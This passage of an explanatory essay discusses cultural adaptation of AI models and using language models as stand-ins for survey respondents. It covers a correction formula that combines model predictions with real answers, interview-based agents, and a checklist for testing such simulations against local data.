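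The study is therefore weak evidence that reducing WEIRD bias generally makes a model's answers more discriminatory. But the Tajik example doesn't depend on it. On some questions, matching local opinion is a bad goal for an assistant, even if the correction works perfectly.

Supporters of local values can reply that a limit on discrimination need not be Western. African, Arab and Southeast Asian states have adopted their own human rights charters, and Zhou and colleagues found most of the articles fundamentally similar. A developer could use what the documents share as a limit that no local majority can override, and adapt the assistant to local values within that limit. Zhou and colleagues suggest writing human rights principles into a model's constitution, though they expect this to resolve only part of the conflict.

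Defenders of a common standard can answer that even within those limits, a country's average is a poor guide to an individual. In the Ghent study, even Europeans of the same country and background differed widely in how much they agreed with a model. An assistant that treats every Jordanian as devout replaces a Western default with a stereotype. But keeping the Western default also makes an assumption about the user, as when Indian users were offered Christmas.

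Separating knowledge from endorsement resolves much of this dispute. An assistant that knows what people do at Diwali, or how formally an Indian employee would write to a manager, violates nobody's rights, and most of the harm that Agarwal and colleagues measured concerned this kind of knowledge. The sides conflict over a smaller set of questions, where a majority would restrict or punish someone. For example, in Pourdavood's test, a father's parents want him to condemn his gay son. If the father lives in Egypt, good advice has to take account of Egyptian law and of how relatives and neighbours may react. But the fact that most Egyptians would condemn the son doesn't mean the assistant should recommend it.

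The better target for an assistant, then, is to know local conditions accurately, attend to what users say about their own values, and protect people from harm equally everywhere. Zhang and colleagues' survey gives this some support, because the average preference in all five countries was close to the balanced answer. People who believe an assistant should uphold their community's morality would still object, and no measurement can show they are wrong.

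### Correcting simulated answers with real ones

A model that stands in for survey respondents is meant to match the answers people would give, so a researcher can estimate its error from a small sample of people and subtract it. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested this correction on three American survey questions, about daily calorie intake, living standards compared with one's parents', and how well Supreme Court justices keep politics out of their decisions.

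The researcher needs basic facts, such as age and income, about a large group of N people, and real answers from a separate random sample of n people. The model predicts an answer ŷ for everyone in both groups. If y is a person's real answer, the corrected average is:

θ̂ = (λ/N) Σ ŷ_i + (1/n) Σ (y_j − λŷ_j)

The first sum runs over the large group and the second over the people who answered. λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the model's predictions get. When λ is 0, the result is the average of the real answers.

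In this invented example, a firm wants to know how likely Nigerians are to buy a product, on a scale from 1 to 10. The model's predictions for 10,000 people average 7.0. The firm then asks 100 people, whose answers average 5.4, while the model's predictions for those 100 average 6.8. With λ = 1, the corrected estimate is 7.0 + (5.4 − 6.8) = 5.6. With λ = 0.3, it is 2.1 + (5.4 − 2.04) = 5.46. The correction removes the model's 1.4-point error, and the model contributes only a small adjustment for slight differences between the 100 people and the 10,000.

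That adjustment is useful only if it makes the estimate more precise than the 100 answers alone. The variance of the corrected average is:

Var(θ̂) = λ² Var(ŷ)/N + Var(y − λŷ)/n

The variance of the real answers alone is Var(y)/n. When N is very large, the first term almost disappears, and the best choice of λ reduces the second to (1 − ρ²) Var(y)/n. Here ρ is the correlation between predicted and real answers across people in the population. With the model's help, 100 real answers are therefore worth 100/(1 − ρ²):

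| Correlation between predicted and real answers | What 100 real answers are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.03 | 100.1 |
| 0.20 | 104 |
| 0.35 | 114 |
| 0.50 | 133 |
| 0.70 | 196 |

The model saves many interviews only if it can predict how individuals differ from their compatriots. Chuyao Wang's small models, whose correlations within countries were typically below 0.03, would save almost no interviews. A model that predicts the same answer for everyone saves none, because that answer cancels out of the formula. Fine-tuning that narrows the range of simulated opinion can therefore make a model useless for this purpose even while improving its accuracy.

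Krsteski and colleagues' results follow this pattern. The four methods that used language models alone had a bias of 35% to 86%, where bias is the error as a percentage of the true average. They report a range of 24% to 86%, but the 24% comes from a baseline that used no language model and relied on people's answers from the day before or on random ones. The 86% comes mainly from a model fine-tuned on opinion questions, which missed average calorie intake by 181%.

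With 100 real answers and the best λ, the average bias fell to between 2.8% and 5.4%, mostly because of the real answers. The best λ averaged 0.15, 0.3 and 0.05 on the three questions, so the model's predictions got little weight. Adding them made 100 real answers as useful as 101 to 107 on average, and 114 at best. With full weight on the predictions (λ = 1), 100 real answers were only as useful as 57 to 68, so the firm would have done better without the model.

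The correction applies to one average at a time and needs real answers to every new question. It cannot use real answers that the model was trained on, and it leaves the individual simulated answers as wrong as before. Correcting the overall figure for calorie intake raised the error for women from 4.6% to 7.3%, but lowered it for the other six groups tested. With 1,000 real answers to divide, the researchers got the lowest bias by using 200 for fine-tuning and 800 for the correction.

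Every respondent was American and all the prompts were in English. The formula would work just as well in Nigeria with a random sample, but the saving could be smaller if the model is worse at predicting how Nigerians differ from one another.

### Agents built from two-hour interviews

Another approach gives the model far more information about each person. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 American adults about their lives and opinions for about two hours each. A model then read each transcript and answered survey questions as the person interviewed.

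The first version of the study became known for one figure. As *The Limits of Simulated Societies* recounts, the agents matched people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. A revision in November 2026 repeated the test with Claude Opus 5.5 and added useful comparisons:

| Method | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| The most common answer every time | 59.3% |
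| Claude with demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Claude with the person's answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| Claude with the interview | 69.4% |
| Claude with both | 72.8% |
| Decision trees trained on survey answers, with no language model | 72.6% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Always giving the most common answer would score 75% when measured against people's own consistency, so 85% was a smaller achievement than it sounds. Interviews still improved the score, and combining them with survey answers also raised the spread ratio from 0.70 to 0.87. But the agents exaggerated the effects of five psychology experiments by a median factor of 4.9 (8.2 with demographic facts alone), and they predicted choices in games with real money no better than before. Decision trees did as well as Claude on the survey but, unlike Claude, had to learn from other participants'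 answers to the same question.

Park and colleagues write that their findings do not establish that simulations can or should replace human observations. Several of them have stakes in companies that build such simulations, which gives their caution more weight. The method also requires interviewing people first. Participants were paid $60 each, about $63,000 in total, and only 2.3% of them had not finished high school, against a target of 10.6%. For a country with few surveys, two-hour interviews are an even more expensive way to collect the missing data than surveys would be. They make most sense where researchers will want to ask the same simulated people many later questions on related subjects.

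### What to test and when to stop

Someone deciding whether to use a corrected model as a stand-in could proceed as follows:

1. Write down the number that the decision depends on. A national percentage, the difference between two groups and the links between opinions each need a separate test, and a model can pass one and fail the others.

2. Collect held-out local data, meaning answers from local people that nobody has used to write the prompt, train the model or choose its settings. The people should be a random sample of the population, answering in their own language. With 100 people, the margin of error on a percentage is about 10 points either way, so the test will catch only large errors. About 400 people are needed for a margin of 5 points, and the same number again for each group that matters separately.

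3. Include questions that few polls have asked. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, by Morris, Leff and Enns, a simulation came within 2.1 points of a real poll on Donald Trump's approval but missed by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. The polling firm that published the test has an interest in the result, but a model may well have read the polls on a famous question.

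4. Compare the model with cheap alternatives, such as the last survey, the average of neighbouring countries or a regression on a few facts about each person. Stop using the model if one of these is as accurate, or if the wrong country's name works as well in the prompt as the right one.

5. Check each important group and topic separately, including the spread of answers. If the error for a group is large enough to change the decision, ask that group directly, even if the national average is good.

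6. If the model passes, combine its predictions with the real answers by the formula above and calculate the gain in precision. When the corrected estimate is no more precise than the real answers alone, report the real answers.

For an assistant, the held-out data should come from local people who compare replies from before and after the correction without knowing which is which. These judges should include members of groups that the majority dislikes, and they should check the replies for errors about local conditions and for assumptions about the user. The developer should abandon the correction if local people do not prefer the corrected replies, or if it makes replies to a minority more hostile or less safe. An average preference score could easily hide harm to a minority, because most of the judges belong to the majority.

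Both tests have to be repeated when the developer releases a new version of the model. They also depend on the respondents being people. Pew Research Center describes how someone with five automated accounts, each taking 200 one-dollar surveys a day, could in theory earn $30,000 a month from online panels that anyone can join. If a firm checks its simulated Nigerian respondents against such a panel, the panel's answers may also come from a language model.

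A model is usually hardest to trust for the populations where it would save the most work. Where surveys are rare, the model has had less to learn from, and researchers lack the data to detect its mistakes. Its predictions are also likely to add less to a small sample of real answers. Researchers therefore learn more from a few hundred interviews in Libya or rural Ethiopia than from the same number in Ohio, where earlier surveys already give a fair idea of the answer.

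Those interviews can be expensive or dangerous, and a rough guess may be better than none when a decision cannot wait. A model can still help by drafting questions, suggesting which ones might divide people, or translating a questionnaire for a native speaker to check. If nobody can reach the population, the honest course is to label the model's figure as a guess with an unknown error, and not to rely on it for decisions where a wrong figure would do serious harm.
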